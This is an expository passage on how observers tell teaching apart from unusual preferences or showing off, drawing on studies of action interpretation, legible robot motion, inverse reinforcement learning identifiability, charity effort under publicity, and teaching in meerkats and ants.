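The island viewers had two options, work or signaling. When Schachner and Carey asked an open question and gave no hint of an audience, many people gave a different explanation. Their animation showed a character, Tim, who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again, slid to the other side and back, and so on. Some viewers saw Tim in an empty space, while others saw him make the same movements to put colored balls into boxes of the same color.

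All 26 people who saw the balls said Tim meant to sort them. Of the 102 who saw the empty space, 50 said Tim meant to make the movements, for instance "to jump and land and turn". Thirty-three mentioned an outside goal, such as reaching for something invisible in the air. Seven gave both kinds of goal.

This is an everyday version of the different-reward hypothesis, because it treats the movement as something Tim values for itself. People who gave this explanation also made different predictions. Leaving out the seven who gave both explanations, 36 of the 43 people who took the movements to be the goal gave answers consistent with Tim continuing the pattern. Among those who watched the same video but inferred an outside goal, only 15 of 26 did, about what guessing would produce.

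Two more experiments narrowed down when people reach this conclusion. In one, a machine pushed Tim through the movements while he slept, and none of 30 viewers said the movements were his goal. In the other, Tim held a star and jumped toward a box with a star on it. No one thought jumping was the goal until he also jumped away from the box, and then 10 of 30 did. Adding one, two or three more rounds of jumping back and forth hardly changed this (12, 13 and 10 of 30). On the island, by contrast, each added repetition raised the rating for signaling by about 1.4 points even though the total distance stayed the same, so repetition seems to matter more when there is someone to signal to.

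Tim's routine in empty space had no purpose beyond the movements themselves, but the detour over orange also ends at the goal. Schachner and Carey expect people to infer two goals in a case like the detour, performing the movements and getting the result. That describes a person who likes orange quite well, though their experiments did not test this prediction.

Both lines of research start by inferring that a person's goal is the movement itself. Royka and colleagues argued in 2018 that repeating a movement without changing anything in the world reveals this goal, which in turn reveals an intention to communicate. Schachner and Carey explain the movement by that goal alone.

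Even the way researchers sort answers can favor one explanation. In one of their later studies, Royka and colleagues asked people what a woman was doing when she made odd, repeated hand movements. Of the American participants' answers that the researchers classed as either communicative or world-directed, about 81 percent were communicative for these videos. Across all the videos, 37 percent of the Americans' answers fell into neither class, including those that only described the movements. Schachner and Carey would have counted some of these descriptions as goals, at least in reply to a question about intention. To check that their own participants weren't describing movements for lack of a better answer, they asked what Tim was keeping secret, and nobody said it was the movements. Royka and colleagues report the same overall pattern when they include every answer, so leaving some out doesn't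 undo their finding, but it makes the rival explanation harder to see.

### What an onlooker changes

The two findings are compatible once we account for whether anyone is watching. Royka and colleagues replicated the finding that people can take a movement to be its own goal, but they also found that people interpret the movement as communicative if an observer is present.

The earlier example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the person appears to be alone, so the prior for teaching falls from 0.30 to 0.01 and the prior for noise rises to 0.94. After the detour, the liking for orange has a probability of 36 percent and teaching has 7 percent. With an onlooker, the liking had 12 percent and teaching had 74 percent. The path and its probability under each explanation are the same in both cases, and only the priors for teaching and noise differ. The higher prior for teaching changes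 the ratio from 5:1 in favor of the liking to 6:1 in favor of teaching.

The presence of an onlooker can reasonably count as some evidence of teaching, since people rarely teach when no one is watching. But people who like orange also walk over it when others are around, so an observer who treats every odd movement made in front of others as teaching will misread them.

### Teaching and wanting at the same time

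Royka and colleagues treat world-directed and communicative goals as mutually exclusive, which they name as a limitation. To adapt their example, a person hammering a nail in front of an apprentice is moving a hammer, driving in a nail and showing how to use the tool at the same time.

This matters for the detour because the pedagogic demonstrator in the tile game is also trying to reach the goal. Their path ends there, so a world-directed goal explains it fairly well. The path resembles those that wandered in one general direction, which viewers found less communicative than the model predicted. Looking for movements with no practical purpose works for waves and winks, but it is likely to miss someone who teaches a task by doing it.

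Gong and colleagues directly tested the idea that practical and communicative goals compete. If they do, a drinking movement should seem most communicative when there is no cup in sight. Viewers instead rated it most communicative with an untouched cup within reach. They correctly identified the action 98 percent of the time with the object in hand, 85 percent with the object within reach and 42 percent with no object. Overall, they rated a clip 1.37 points higher when they had identified the action correctly. Recognizing what the movement is for seems to help people see it as a message. However, the viewers decided for themselves what "communicative" meant, and some may have been rating how clearly the clip conveyed its subject rather than whether the actress was addressing anyone.

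Treating the goals as exclusive also overlooks the possibility that someone is teaching and has an unusual reward. A dance teacher who exaggerates a step is communicating, and the class should still learn to do the step. Similarly, someone who likes orange may cross it to show a friend that it's worth seeking out. An observer who correctly decides that this person is teaching, but infers from this that they have the ordinary reward, will wrongly conclude that orange is merely safe.

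## Changing the situation

A teacher exaggerates to keep an observer from drawing the wrong conclusion, so the exaggeration should change when different wrong conclusions become plausible. Someone who likes a movement for its own sake has no reason to adapt it to what an observer might believe. An observer who has seen one detour can therefore learn more by watching the same person in a situation where the two explanations predict different behavior than by studying the first path more closely.

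### Reaching for one of two cups

Two cups stand on a table, and a person reaches for the one on the right. Their hand first swings out to the right instead of going straight to the cup. The person may be showing early which cup they want, or they may enjoy sweeping movements.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, developed a measure of how clearly a reach shows its goal, so that robots could move in ways their human coworkers understand. They call a motion legible if an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. A straight reach is the most predictable, but early on it could be heading for either cup.

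The observer in their model expects efficient motion, so a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost $C$. Once the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's belief that the goal is $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{\int_{\xi_{Q\to G}} e^{-C[\xi]}}{\int_{\xi_{S\to G}} e^{-C[\xi]}}$$

The upper integral covers every way of finishing the reach from $Q$, and the lower one covers every way of making the whole reach from $S$. The legibility of a path that lasts until time $T$ is the average belief in the true goal $G^*$ along the way, with more weight on the early part:

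$$L(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

If cost is just path length, and we approximate each integral by its shortest path, the belief depends on how much closer the hand has come to each cup. Suppose the target is 40 cm ahead of the hand and 10 cm to the right, the rival is 20 cm to the left of the target, and every extra 4 cm makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Halfway through a straight reach to the target, the hand has come 20.6 cm closer to the target but only 16.2 cm closer to the rival, so the odds are about 3:1 for the target. The table shows the belief in the target at the halfway point for three paths in each of three situations.

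| Hand at the halfway point | Rival left of the target | Rival right of the target | No rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm left of the straight line | 39% | 80% | 100% |
| On the straight line | 75% | 66% | 100% |
| 7 cm right of the straight line | 92% | 38% | 100% |

Moving the rival to the other side makes the original curve misleading, so a person who wants to be understood has to curve left instead. Without a rival, every path has a perfect legibility score, so legibility alone gives no reason to reach straight, but any concern for effort does. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) also notes that the expected motion is already legible in an unambiguous situation. Someone who likes swinging to the right does so in all three situations.

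A person who likes curves in either direction is harder to identify by moving the rival, because half of their curves will bend the informative way by chance. Removing the rival is a better test. But neither change can distinguish a teacher from someone who is afraid of knocking over the other cup, since that person also curves away from the cup and reaches straight when it is gone. To tell these two apart, the observer could replace the rival with something fragile that nobody would be reaching for, such as a lit candle. The careful person would still curve away from it, but the teacher would have no reason to.

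The size of the curve is also informative. In the formula, swinging further to the right keeps making the target more likely because the observer has to choose between two cups, but a real observer can decide that the person is doing something else entirely. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how unpredictable their planner could make a path and tested the results on novice users. Legibility increased significantly within the limit, but beyond it users became confused and less confident that they knew the robot's intent. A skilled teacher would stop before that point, so a very exaggerated curve is some evidence for an explanation other than teaching.

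### A wall beside the orange tile

The same kind of test works in the orange grid. In the seven-tile row, the literal observer learns something only when the person steps onto orange from the white tile on its left. Suppose we put a wall between these two tiles. The person can still make an eight-move detour by stepping up from tile 2, but the observer no longer learns anything from it. The detour is now worth 6.98 points to the teacher and the straight route is worth 7.74, so the teacher walks straight to the goal. The tourist, who likes only the first visit to orange, still gets 8.06 points from the detour and takes it.

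After the first demonstration, the odds were 6:1 in favor of teaching over a liking for orange. Suppose that with the wall in place, a teacher takes the detour only by mistake, with probability 0.05, while someone who likes orange still takes it with probability 0.6. If the person takes it again, the odds become

$$\frac{6}{1} \times \frac{0.05}{0.60} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With noise included, also at 0.05, the probability is now 63 percent that the person likes orange, 31 percent that they are teaching and 6 percent that the detours are noise. If the person walks straight to the goal instead, the odds in favor of teaching rise to about 14:1. A second detour shifts the odds against teaching by a factor of 12, while a straight walk shifts them toward teaching by a factor of only 2.4, because even a person who likes orange skips the detour 40 percent of the time.

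### Signaling around the practical goals

Whether people adapt their signals to the alternatives is an empirical question. In the 2021 signaling study by Royka and colleagues, 78 participants played a five-minute game in which they moved a robot's arm over blinking buttons to keep a spaceship flying. Twelve times during the game, an alarm warned of aliens that only a partner could fight off. The partner could not hear the alarm or see the buttons, but could see the arm. The participant's points were to be multiplied by the number of alarms the partner responded to, so it paid both to press buttons and to signal. (There was no partner, so participants never found out whether a signal had worked.)

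All the buttons were in the top half of the screen, and participants knew that their partner knew this. They made 69.3 percent of their signals entirely in the bottom half, and another 8.9 percent crossed both halves. They spent about 2.2 seconds longer in the bottom half during ten-second intervals with an alarm than during those without one.

In a second experiment, with 77 new participants, buttons filled the whole screen, so people could no longer move to an empty area. The researchers expected them to signal by repeating movements instead, since someone who is pressing buttons has no reason to retrace a path. Coders who could not see the buttons or alarms counted about 9.6 more repetitions in the intervals with an alarm.

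The two experiments together support the idea that people signal where a practical explanation is weakest, but the evidence that they change where they move is stronger than the evidence that they change how they move. In the first experiment, 84.6 percent of the signals in the empty half involved repetition, although going there would have been enough in the researchers' model. People may simply like to repeat a signal, whatever the surroundings. The study also compared different people in the two layouts and included nobody who just enjoyed waving their arm, so it doesn't show how well an observer could use a change of layout to tell such a person from a signaler.

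### Teaching without exaggeration

A person who stops exaggerating when the situation changes may still be teaching. In *Guiding Inference*, Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) asked 80 people to reach a target fruit on grids that also contained rocks and two other fruits. Each grid had several shortest routes to the target, some of which ruled out the other fruits sooner. Some people just collected the fruit. Others knew that an observer would later watch their path one move at a time and try to guess the target as early as possible.

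Of the 640 paths, 604 were as short as possible, and the signalers took no more moves than the people playing alone. The other 36 paths looked like mistakes. But the signalers chose differently among the shortest routes. At the start, the probability that a model observer assigned to the correct fruit was about 0.16 higher for the signalers' paths than for those of people playing alone. This difference shrank by about 0.02 with every step as all the paths approached their targets.

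People could partly tell these efficient signals from ordinary walking. When 41 new participants rated 24 of the paths, their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the share of times signalers had produced each path. However, the participants had been told that some players were signaling, and Royka and colleagues leave open whether anyone would suspect it otherwise.

People exaggerate when efficient behavior isn't informative enough, so someone who doesn't exaggerate may still be teaching. If tile 4 in the seven-tile row were orange, the teacher could show that orange is safe by walking straight over it, without taking extra steps. To find out whether someone is teaching, an observer should therefore look at which of several equally short routes they choose, or use a layout in which every efficient route is uninformative.

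### Two environments, one reward

So far, the observer has compared a few explanations chosen in advance. IRL theory addresses the harder problem of how far observations in several environments can narrow down the reward when the observer has not ruled out any rewards. The reward is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it under stated assumptions.

A second environment can show whether the person likes the orange tile itself or what comes after it, if the same move leads somewhere else in that environment. For instance, the observer could put the orange tile in a dead end. If the person still goes out of their way to visit it, they can't be doing so for what used to come next.

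Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. A reward that explains the behavior in both environments has to satisfy

$$\tau \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma v_1(s'_1) = \tau \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma v_2(s'_2)$$

for every tile $s$ and move $a$, where, in each environment, $v$ is the value of being on a tile and $s'$ is the tile that the move leads to. With $n$ tiles and four moves, this makes $4n$ equations for only $2n$ unknown values. If the environments are different enough, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. The constant remains because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice.

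Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test of whether two environments are different enough. They write the equations as a matrix and show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank $2n-1$, one less than the number of unknowns. When the rank is lower, some change to the reward is undetectable in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same failure in terms of values, where one adjustment of the values offsets the change in the first environment and another offsets it in the second.

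Watching a patient and an impatient person with the same reward in the same grid can also be enough, because they give different weight to what comes later. But Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable from any number of environments if the situation includes something that changes independently of the demonstrator, such as the weather. A person may enjoy every sunny moment, but this enjoyment doesn't affect their choices because nothing they do affects the sun. An observer can therefore predict their behavior without knowing about it.

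All of these results require the observer to know how the person plans, including the discount factor, the amount of noise and that the person isn't trying to influence an observer. A teacher violates the last condition. In one grid, the observer may not notice this, because a reward on moves can reproduce any memoryless behavior. In two grids, the observed probabilities contain $6n$ independent numbers and a single reward has only $4n$ to fit them, so there may be no reward that fits a teacher in both. The observer would learn from the misfit that something is wrong with the literal model, but a wrong guess about noise or patience could cause the same misfit.

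### Environments that differ without helping

The theorems also assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every move. With a limited number of demonstrations, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the rank test is passed. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, where the person gets 1 point for every step in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the person does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly.

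These environments are very different, but the person's choices hardly matter in either. The opposite reward, which penalizes state 1, therefore explains the behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. The rank condition holds however small the effect of that one action is. In a third environment, where the person can choose whether to leave state 1, someone acting on the opposite reward scores about 4.81 points lower on the true reward. A point at every step forever is worth 10 at the discount used. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a graded measure of how different two environments are, and prove that when the environments differ enough, an approximately correct reward is safe to use elsewhere.

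Adding more grids is therefore not enough for an observer of detours. If walls force everyone over the orange tile in one grid and keep everyone off it in another, the observer learns nothing about who likes orange, even though the two grids look very different.

People with opposite rewards can make the same choices, even when they choose freely and often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a slippery grid where a person who tries to go right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. Suppose one person gets 3 points for landing directly to the right and nothing for the diagonals, while another loses 3 points for landing directly to the right and gets 3 for either diagonal. Going right is worth 1 point on average to both. If leftward moves have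 the opposite values, the two people behave identically on the slippery grid. When the ground is dry and every move succeeds, the first wants to go right and the second wants to go left.

Skalse and Abate prove that an error this extreme is possible whenever the dynamics differ, even slightly, between the place where an observer learns a reward and the place where they use it. This worst-case result depends on rewards for where a move lands. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the chosen move, as Cao and colleagues assume, this kind of pair cannot occur. That assumption is not always reasonable. In the jumping task of Ho and colleagues, for example, the points a player lost depended on where a random jump landed. To solve the problem in the slippery grid, the observer can also watch the person on dry ground, where the two rewards lead to different choices.

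A teacher can also choose the environments. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out rewards that feedback from a second would rule out. Watching someone in a grid without orange tiles, for example, can't show how they feel about orange. Two grids with the same colors can also differ in how much they reveal about someone's preferences, just because their tiles are arranged differently.

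Their algorithm first picks environments that constrain the reward in complementary ways, then picks demonstrations or other feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each, and held back 10 layouts for evaluation. In the unseen layouts, the learned rewards led to optimal choices on the first kind of grid and nearly optimal choices on the second. Feedback picked at random with the same budget did worse. The number of environments can't explain the difference, because when the algorithm taught by demonstration on the first kind of grid, it used an average of 4.3 environments, compared with 5.2 for random selection.

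In that study, the teacher always behaves optimally and informs the learner by choosing where to act, so it never has to exaggerate. As long as the teacher has a choice of places, this avoids the problem of the learner mistaking a detour for a preference. The learner must also know in advance which features of a grid the reward might depend on.

### When a new situation doesn't separate the explanations

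A change of situation is useful only if it changes what at least one explanation predicts. A mirror image of the original grid gives the teacher and the person who likes orange the same reasons as before. Making tile 4 orange changes the predictions for the teacher and the tourist in the same way. The teacher can now give the lesson on the direct route, and the tourist can enjoy a first visit there, so both walk straight to the goal. The odds stay at 6:1 in both cases.

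The test also depends on what the teacher thinks the observer might believe. Someone may keep curving their reach after the rival cup is gone because they think the observer suspects them of reaching for the sugar bowl. In the grid with the wall, the teacher gives up the detour because the literal observer treats a step up from tile 2 as a slip. But people in the Show group seemed to assume that observers expected much noisier behavior. An observer who expected that much noise would learn about as much from the step up as from the original approach, so the wall would make little difference.

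An observer who is unsure whether the teacher still sees something to teach can't use 0.05 as the probability of a second detour. Suppose there is an even chance that the teacher does, in which case the teacher takes the detour with probability 0.6. Averaging 0.6 and 0.05 gives 0.325, so a second detour lowers the odds only from 6:1 to 3.25:1.

Finally, the liking may depend on the situation. Some people may enjoy curving around things and lose interest when there is nothing to curve around. Someone else may like stepping onto orange only from the left, and will then give up the detour when the wall goes up, as the teacher does. If the liking predicts the second detour no better than teaching does, the detour is no longer evidence for the liking.

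The observer can respond by testing more situations. If a taste is equally likely to produce a detour or not in each new layout, independently of the others, the chance that it matches the teacher in all of five layouts is 1 in 32. Testing more layouts works against arbitrary tastes, but it fails when the taste depends on the same features of the scene as the teacher's behavior. Someone who is afraid of knocking over the other cup will curve their reach away from it wherever it stands, and will keep matching the teacher until the observer replaces that cup with something nobody would reach for.

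## Changing or knowing the audience

Someone who curves their reach around a cup for fear of knocking it over will do so even in an empty room, but someone who curves it to show which cup they want has no reason to when nobody can see. An observer can therefore try to tell these motives apart by comparing how the person behaves in front of different people, without changing anything on the table.

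Some people also exaggerate to impress others. Like teachers, they want to change what an audience believes, but they want to change what it believes about them, for instance to seem graceful, generous or brave. Someone learning a task from them may mistake the flourishes for part of the lesson.

### What each motive predicts

The person in the seven-tile row may be alone, watched by a learner who doesn't know which colors are safe, or watched by someone who does. The person in the row may also be wrong about who is watching.

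When the teacher is alone, there is no belief to raise and so no bonus, and the straight route is better. In front of a naive learner, stepping onto orange earns a large enough belief bonus to make the detour worthwhile, as before. An informed person's belief in the true reward function is already 1, and Bayes' rule keeps it at 1 whatever the teacher does. The teacher therefore gets no bonus on any move and walks straight to the goal.

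The tourist, who likes only the first visit to orange, takes the detour in front of any audience or none.

We can model the wish to impress with a similar bonus. Let $c$ be the audience's belief that the person has some admirable trait, and let $\eta$ be the weight the person gives to it:

$$Q_r(s,c,a) = r(s') + \eta\,(c' - c) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_r(s',c',a')$$

The detour is worthwhile if stepping onto orange earns a bonus of at least 0.836 points, the same threshold as for a liking for it. This bonus also disappears when the person is alone. But it can remain when the audience already knows which tiles are safe, because they may still not know how graceful the walker is.

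A mistake about the audience doesn't change what the tourist does, but the teacher and the person who wants to impress respond to the audience they believe they have. The table gives the predictions, assuming that the detour impresses people.

| Who is watching | Teacher | Likes orange | Wants to impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Straight | Detour | Straight |
| A naive learner | Detour | Detour | Detour |
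| An informed person | Straight | Detour | Detour |
| A naive learner, but the person feels alone | Straight | Detour | Straight |
| Nobody, but the person expects a naive learner | Detour | Detour | Detour |

Comparing how people behave when watched and unwatched shows whether they care about an audience, but not why. Only comparing their behavior in front of naive and informed audiences distinguishes teaching from trying to impress.

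Suppose an observer sees a person take the detour in front of a naive learner. Leaving noise aside, the observer assigns a probability of 60 percent to teaching, 10 percent to a liking for the detour and 30 percent to a wish to impress. As in the earlier examples, a person takes the detour with probability 0.6 if they have a reason to and 0.05 if they don't.

| What the observer sees next | Teaching | Liking | Impressing |
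|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Straight when alone | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Straight when alone, straight before an informed person | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Straight when alone, detour before an informed person | 13% | 11% | 77% |

Seeing the person walk straight when alone more than halves the probability that they exaggerate simply because they like to. The odds of teaching versus impressing stay at 2:1, because both motives predict a straight walk equally well when there is no audience.

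### What the learner has to be naive about

The teacher's decision to step onto orange depends on whether the learner already knows about orange, not on how much the learner knows overall. Suppose a learner knows about purple and blue but not orange. Only two reward functions remain, so the learner's belief in the true one starts at 1/2, and the step onto orange raises it to 0.975. The detour is then worth about 11.27 points to the teacher, more than it is with a complete beginner. If the learner instead knows about orange but not purple or blue, the learner gains nothing from the step, so the teacher walks straight to the goal.

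Comparing these two learners is a better test than comparing a novice with an expert. Novices and experts tend to differ in age, status and how easily they are impressed, and a demonstrator may respond to any of these differences.

The comparison can still mislead, because some people who want to impress prefer a naive audience. Crossing orange looks brave to someone who thinks it may be dangerous, but not to someone who knows it is safe. A bluffer therefore takes the detour only in front of the first person, just as a teacher does. So the test works only if the exaggeration would impress an informed person at least as much as a naive one.

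Shyness can also make behavior depend on the audience. Someone who likes orange but finds this embarrassing might take the detour only when alone. Teaching predicts the opposite difference between watched and unwatched behavior.

### Working harder when others will know

People change their behavior for audiences they have nothing to teach. Economists tested this with 161 Princeton undergraduates in an experiment called Click for Charity. Each student could alternately press two keys for up to five minutes, and the researchers donated money to a charity for every pair of presses. The rate started at 1 cent per pair and fell in steps to a hundredth of a cent for each pair above 1,200.

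The researchers randomly varied three things. The charity was either the American Red Cross, which most students on campus approved of, or the National Rifle Association, which most did not. Some students worked anonymously, while others had to tell the other participants at the end which charity they had worked for and how much they had raised. Some students also earned as much for themselves as they raised for the charity, and those who weren't anonymous had to reveal this too.

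The table shows the average number of pairs that students pressed for the Red Cross.

| | Anonymous | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Donation only | 517 | 900 |
| Donation and personal pay | 737 | 814 |

Among students who weren't paid personally, those who expected to report their effort did about 74 percent more work. The best explanation is that they wanted others to see them as generous. They weren't teaching anyone how to press keys. They also weren't simply showing off their speed, because publicity made no significant difference when the work benefited the Rifle Association, and students pressed only 200 to 300 key pairs on average either way.

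Pay raised effort significantly when students worked anonymously but not when they worked in public. The researchers had predicted this, since a student who earns money may be working for the money, which makes the effort weaker evidence of generosity. This is explaining away again, but here the person acting anticipates it. Fatigue doesn't account for the result, because 26 other students who were paid well to press as many keys as possible averaged 1,290 pairs. A similar trial with 151 people on exercise bikes at an MIT gym gave a weaker result in the same direction, though the researchers did not assign pay at random in that trial.

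Publicly paying someone to cross orange may not reveal whether they wanted to impress or to teach, because the payment can undermine both aims by giving the audience another explanation for the crossing. If the payment is large enough to make even a dangerous tile worth crossing, a learner who knows about it can't conclude that orange is safe.

### Changing behavior only for the naive

Biologists who want to know whether animals teach have to rely on behavior, since they can't ask the animals. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, proposed a definition that many later studies use. An animal teaches if it meets three criteria:

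1. It changes its behavior only in the presence of a naive observer.
2. It pays a cost for this, or at least gets no immediate benefit.
3. The observer acquires knowledge or a skill sooner or more efficiently than it otherwise would.

The word "only" in the first criterion excludes an animal that behaves the same way when alone or in front of informed companions. The second is meant to exclude animals that act for their own immediate gain. It works well for gains that biologists can measure, such as food. Enjoyment is also an immediate benefit, but it is hard to observe in an animal.

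The third criterion has no counterpart in the model of the pedagogic demonstrator, who wants to raise an observer's belief but may fail. An inept teacher can therefore be pedagogic under the model without teaching by Caro and Hauser's definition. Their definition also doesn't require the animal to want anyone to learn. They argue that natural selection could favor instruction even if the instructor neither attributes mental states to its pupil nor is sensitive to the pupil's changing skills.

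When a worker ant of the species *Temnothorax albipennis* leads a naive follower to food, it travels about four times more slowly than it would alone and continues only after the follower taps it with its antennae. The follower finds the food considerably faster than it would alone. This exaggeration for a naive audience disadvantages the leader and benefits the learner, but a simple response to tapping could produce it, without the leader knowing what the follower knows.

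Hoppitt et al. (2008) argue that Hamilton's rule better explains which animals teach than reasoning based on human abilities does. The rule states that selection favors helping if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two animals are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. This addresses why teaching evolved but does not establish what the animal is trying to do.

The criteria can also be too easy to meet. Parents that feed their young behave differently around them, put themselves at a disadvantage, and may leave the young with a preference for the food they were given, but most of this is just feeding. Some biologists therefore also ask whether the behavior exists to promote learning or has another main function.

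### Live prey for meerkat pups

Meerkats are small mongooses that live in groups of 3 to 40 in southern Africa. The University of Cambridge's *Wild meerkats school their young* explains that young pups can't find their own prey, so older group members, called helpers, feed them in response to their begging calls. The prey includes scorpions, which can sting and pinch.

In a study published in 2006, Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe examined whether helpers also teach pups to handle this prey. According to the Mail & Guardian, they watched 13 groups in South Africa's Kuruman River Reserve for more than 2,000 hours over 22 months.

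Milius reported in *Science News* that in more than 2,000 feedings, 65 percent of the prey that helpers gave to the youngest pups was alive, compared with almost 90 percent for the oldest. Helpers sometimes removed a scorpion's sting first, so live prey wasn't always fully dangerous. The main drawback for helpers was that pups let live prey escape. A helper can kill its catch with a single bite, but after handing over live prey it spends time watching the pup and retrieving what gets away.

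Helpers gave live prey even to young pups that regularly lost it. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that helpers leave prey alive to save themselves the trouble of killing it. If that were the reason, they should give live prey mainly to pups that can already deal with it.

Pups become more skilled as they get older, so the feeding records alone can't show what the helpers were responding to. Thornton and McAuliffe played recorded begging calls to find out. Helpers brought more live prey when groups with young pups heard the calls of older ones, and killed more of the prey when groups with older pups heard the calls of young ones.

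This resembles the condition in which the demonstrator is wrong about the audience. Helpers often catch prey where they can hear the pups but not see them, and their behavior depended on the pups they seemed to hear rather than the ones actually there. A fixed habit of leaving prey alive would not have changed with the recordings. A wish to impress the other adults would not obviously explain the change either, since the adults in the group were the same.

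However, the experiment does not show that helpers represent what a pup knows or want it to learn. The recordings led them to bring live prey to pups that were too young to handle it, because they were using the sound of the calls as a guide to age.

To test whether practice helps, the researchers gave some pups four live, stingless scorpions a day for three days. Siblings got dead scorpions or hard-boiled egg. All the pups that had practiced on live scorpions then subdued a new one, while two-thirds of those fed egg let it escape. Better nutrition can't explain the difference, because the egg weighed the same as the scorpions. But people supplied the scorpions, so the experiment shows only that the kind of practice helpers provide is useful. It doesn't show that pups with more generous helpers learn faster.

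Caro told Milius that the experiments satisfy the criteria. Others object to what the criteria measure. In *Teachers in the wild*, Csibra (2007) accepts that such behavior helps young animals acquire skills but argues that it could not pass on cultural knowledge, which is arguably the purpose of human teaching. Byrne and Rapaport (2011) think the definition is too restrictive, partly because it misses teaching that corrects slow learners' mistakes. Thornton and McAuliffe (2012) welcome more research on the thinking behind human teaching but defend the functional approach.

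The objection about slow learners also applies to human demonstrations. A parent may repeat a step for a child who has seen it many times and still gets it wrong. An observer who counts the child as informed because the child has seen the step before will conclude that the parent isn't teaching.

The meerkats also show that teachers don't always exaggerate more for beginners. They make the extra effort of providing live prey more often for older pups, because those pups are ready for a harder lesson. To predict how a teacher will treat different learners, an observer needs to know what each could learn next.

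### Telling the observer that it is a lesson

Sometimes observers are told the demonstrator's intent and don't have to infer it. Ho and colleagues tested how much this helps in Experiment 1b of *Communication in Action*. They showed new participants the 464 paths that the Do and Show groups had produced in the tile game. They told some participants that the player was communicating on purpose and told the others nothing about intent. The participants then judged whether each color was safe or dangerous and rated their confidence.

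In a logistic regression, the label multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.14, which was only just statistically significant. Watching a Show path instead of a Do path multiplied the odds by 1.5. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 percent of the time, the label would increase this to about 82 percent and a Show path to about 86 percent.

The label affected confidence much more than accuracy. It raised the average confidence rating by 3.57 points, compared with 3.34 for Show paths. Knowing that someone means to teach can therefore raise people's confidence about as much as a real demonstration does, while improving their answers less.

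When observers were told that a Do player was communicating, the label was false. If the label helped because it correctly identified a teacher, it should have helped more with Show paths than with Do paths. Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction between the label and the kind of path, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

Experiment 2b used the jumping task. The 320 observers each watched 16 rounds and judged whether the green tiles were strong or weak. Half were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the answer. Show paths multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 2.31, but this information about the partner had no effect (coefficient −0.01, $p = .90$). Neither the information nor the kind of path affected confidence.

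Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different result. The jumping task had only two possible answers, compared with eight reward functions in the tile game, and the large difference between Show and Do paths may have limited the label's effect. Their simulations also predicted little difference between literal and pragmatic observers. If a literal reading already leads to the right answer, knowing that the demonstrator is teaching can't help much.

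Observers could not answer in either task that the player enjoyed the detour or the jump, so both experiments are a weak test of how useful the label would be to someone wondering whether the demonstrator likes orange. A label should matter most when observers would infer a different reward depending on whether they interpret the behavior as teaching or as ordinary action, and these experiments excluded most such cases.

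### Addressing the observer directly

The label had a larger effect in a study by Butler and Markman (2012) that Ho and colleagues later modeled. Children aged 3 and 4 watched an experimenter tidy up objects, including paper clips and an unfamiliar wooden block. The block came to rest on the clips, which stuck to it. For some children, the experimenter seemed to drop the block and said "Oops!" For others, he placed it there on purpose without engaging the child. For the rest, he told the child to look and then placed it there on purpose. Afterwards, the children got blocks and clips that did not stick together.

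If the experimenter had addressed them, the 4-year-olds tried harder to pick up clips with the new blocks and explored the blocks more. There was no detectable difference between those who had seen an accident and those who had seen a deliberate act without being addressed. The 3-year-olds did not show this pattern.

The pragmatic model explains the effect in two steps. The experimenter seems to be putting things away, and placing the block on the clips doesn't help with that. A literal observer can only treat the movement as noise, which is why a slip of the hand and an unexplained choice have the same effect. A pragmatic observer can first explain it as an attempt to inform. Evidence the experimenter chose to produce is then more likely to reflect how such blocks generally behave, so the observer draws a stronger conclusion from it.

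Ho and colleagues also modeled a study by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) of when infants copy an unusual way of reaching a goal as a step that matters in itself. The study crossed communicative cues with whether the demonstrator's hands were free or occupied. An adult whose hands are full might switch on a lamp with their forehead as a sensible substitute, so an infant with free hands has no reason to copy the movement. If the adult's hands are free, the movement needs another explanation.

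Without communicative cues, that explanation could be noise or the adult's own taste, and neither gives the infant much reason to copy the action. With the cues, a pragmatic observer can infer that the adult chose the forehead to show that it is part of the procedure. Infants should therefore copy most when the adult communicates and has free hands. Ho and colleagues report that their approach captures the main qualitative findings of this study and the others they revisited.

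Occupied hands make an odd movement sensible here, as the lakes did on the island, but the infant also has to decide whether to adopt the movement. A different reward could also explain the free-handed adult's movement, but an infant who accepts that explanation learns only what that adult enjoys.

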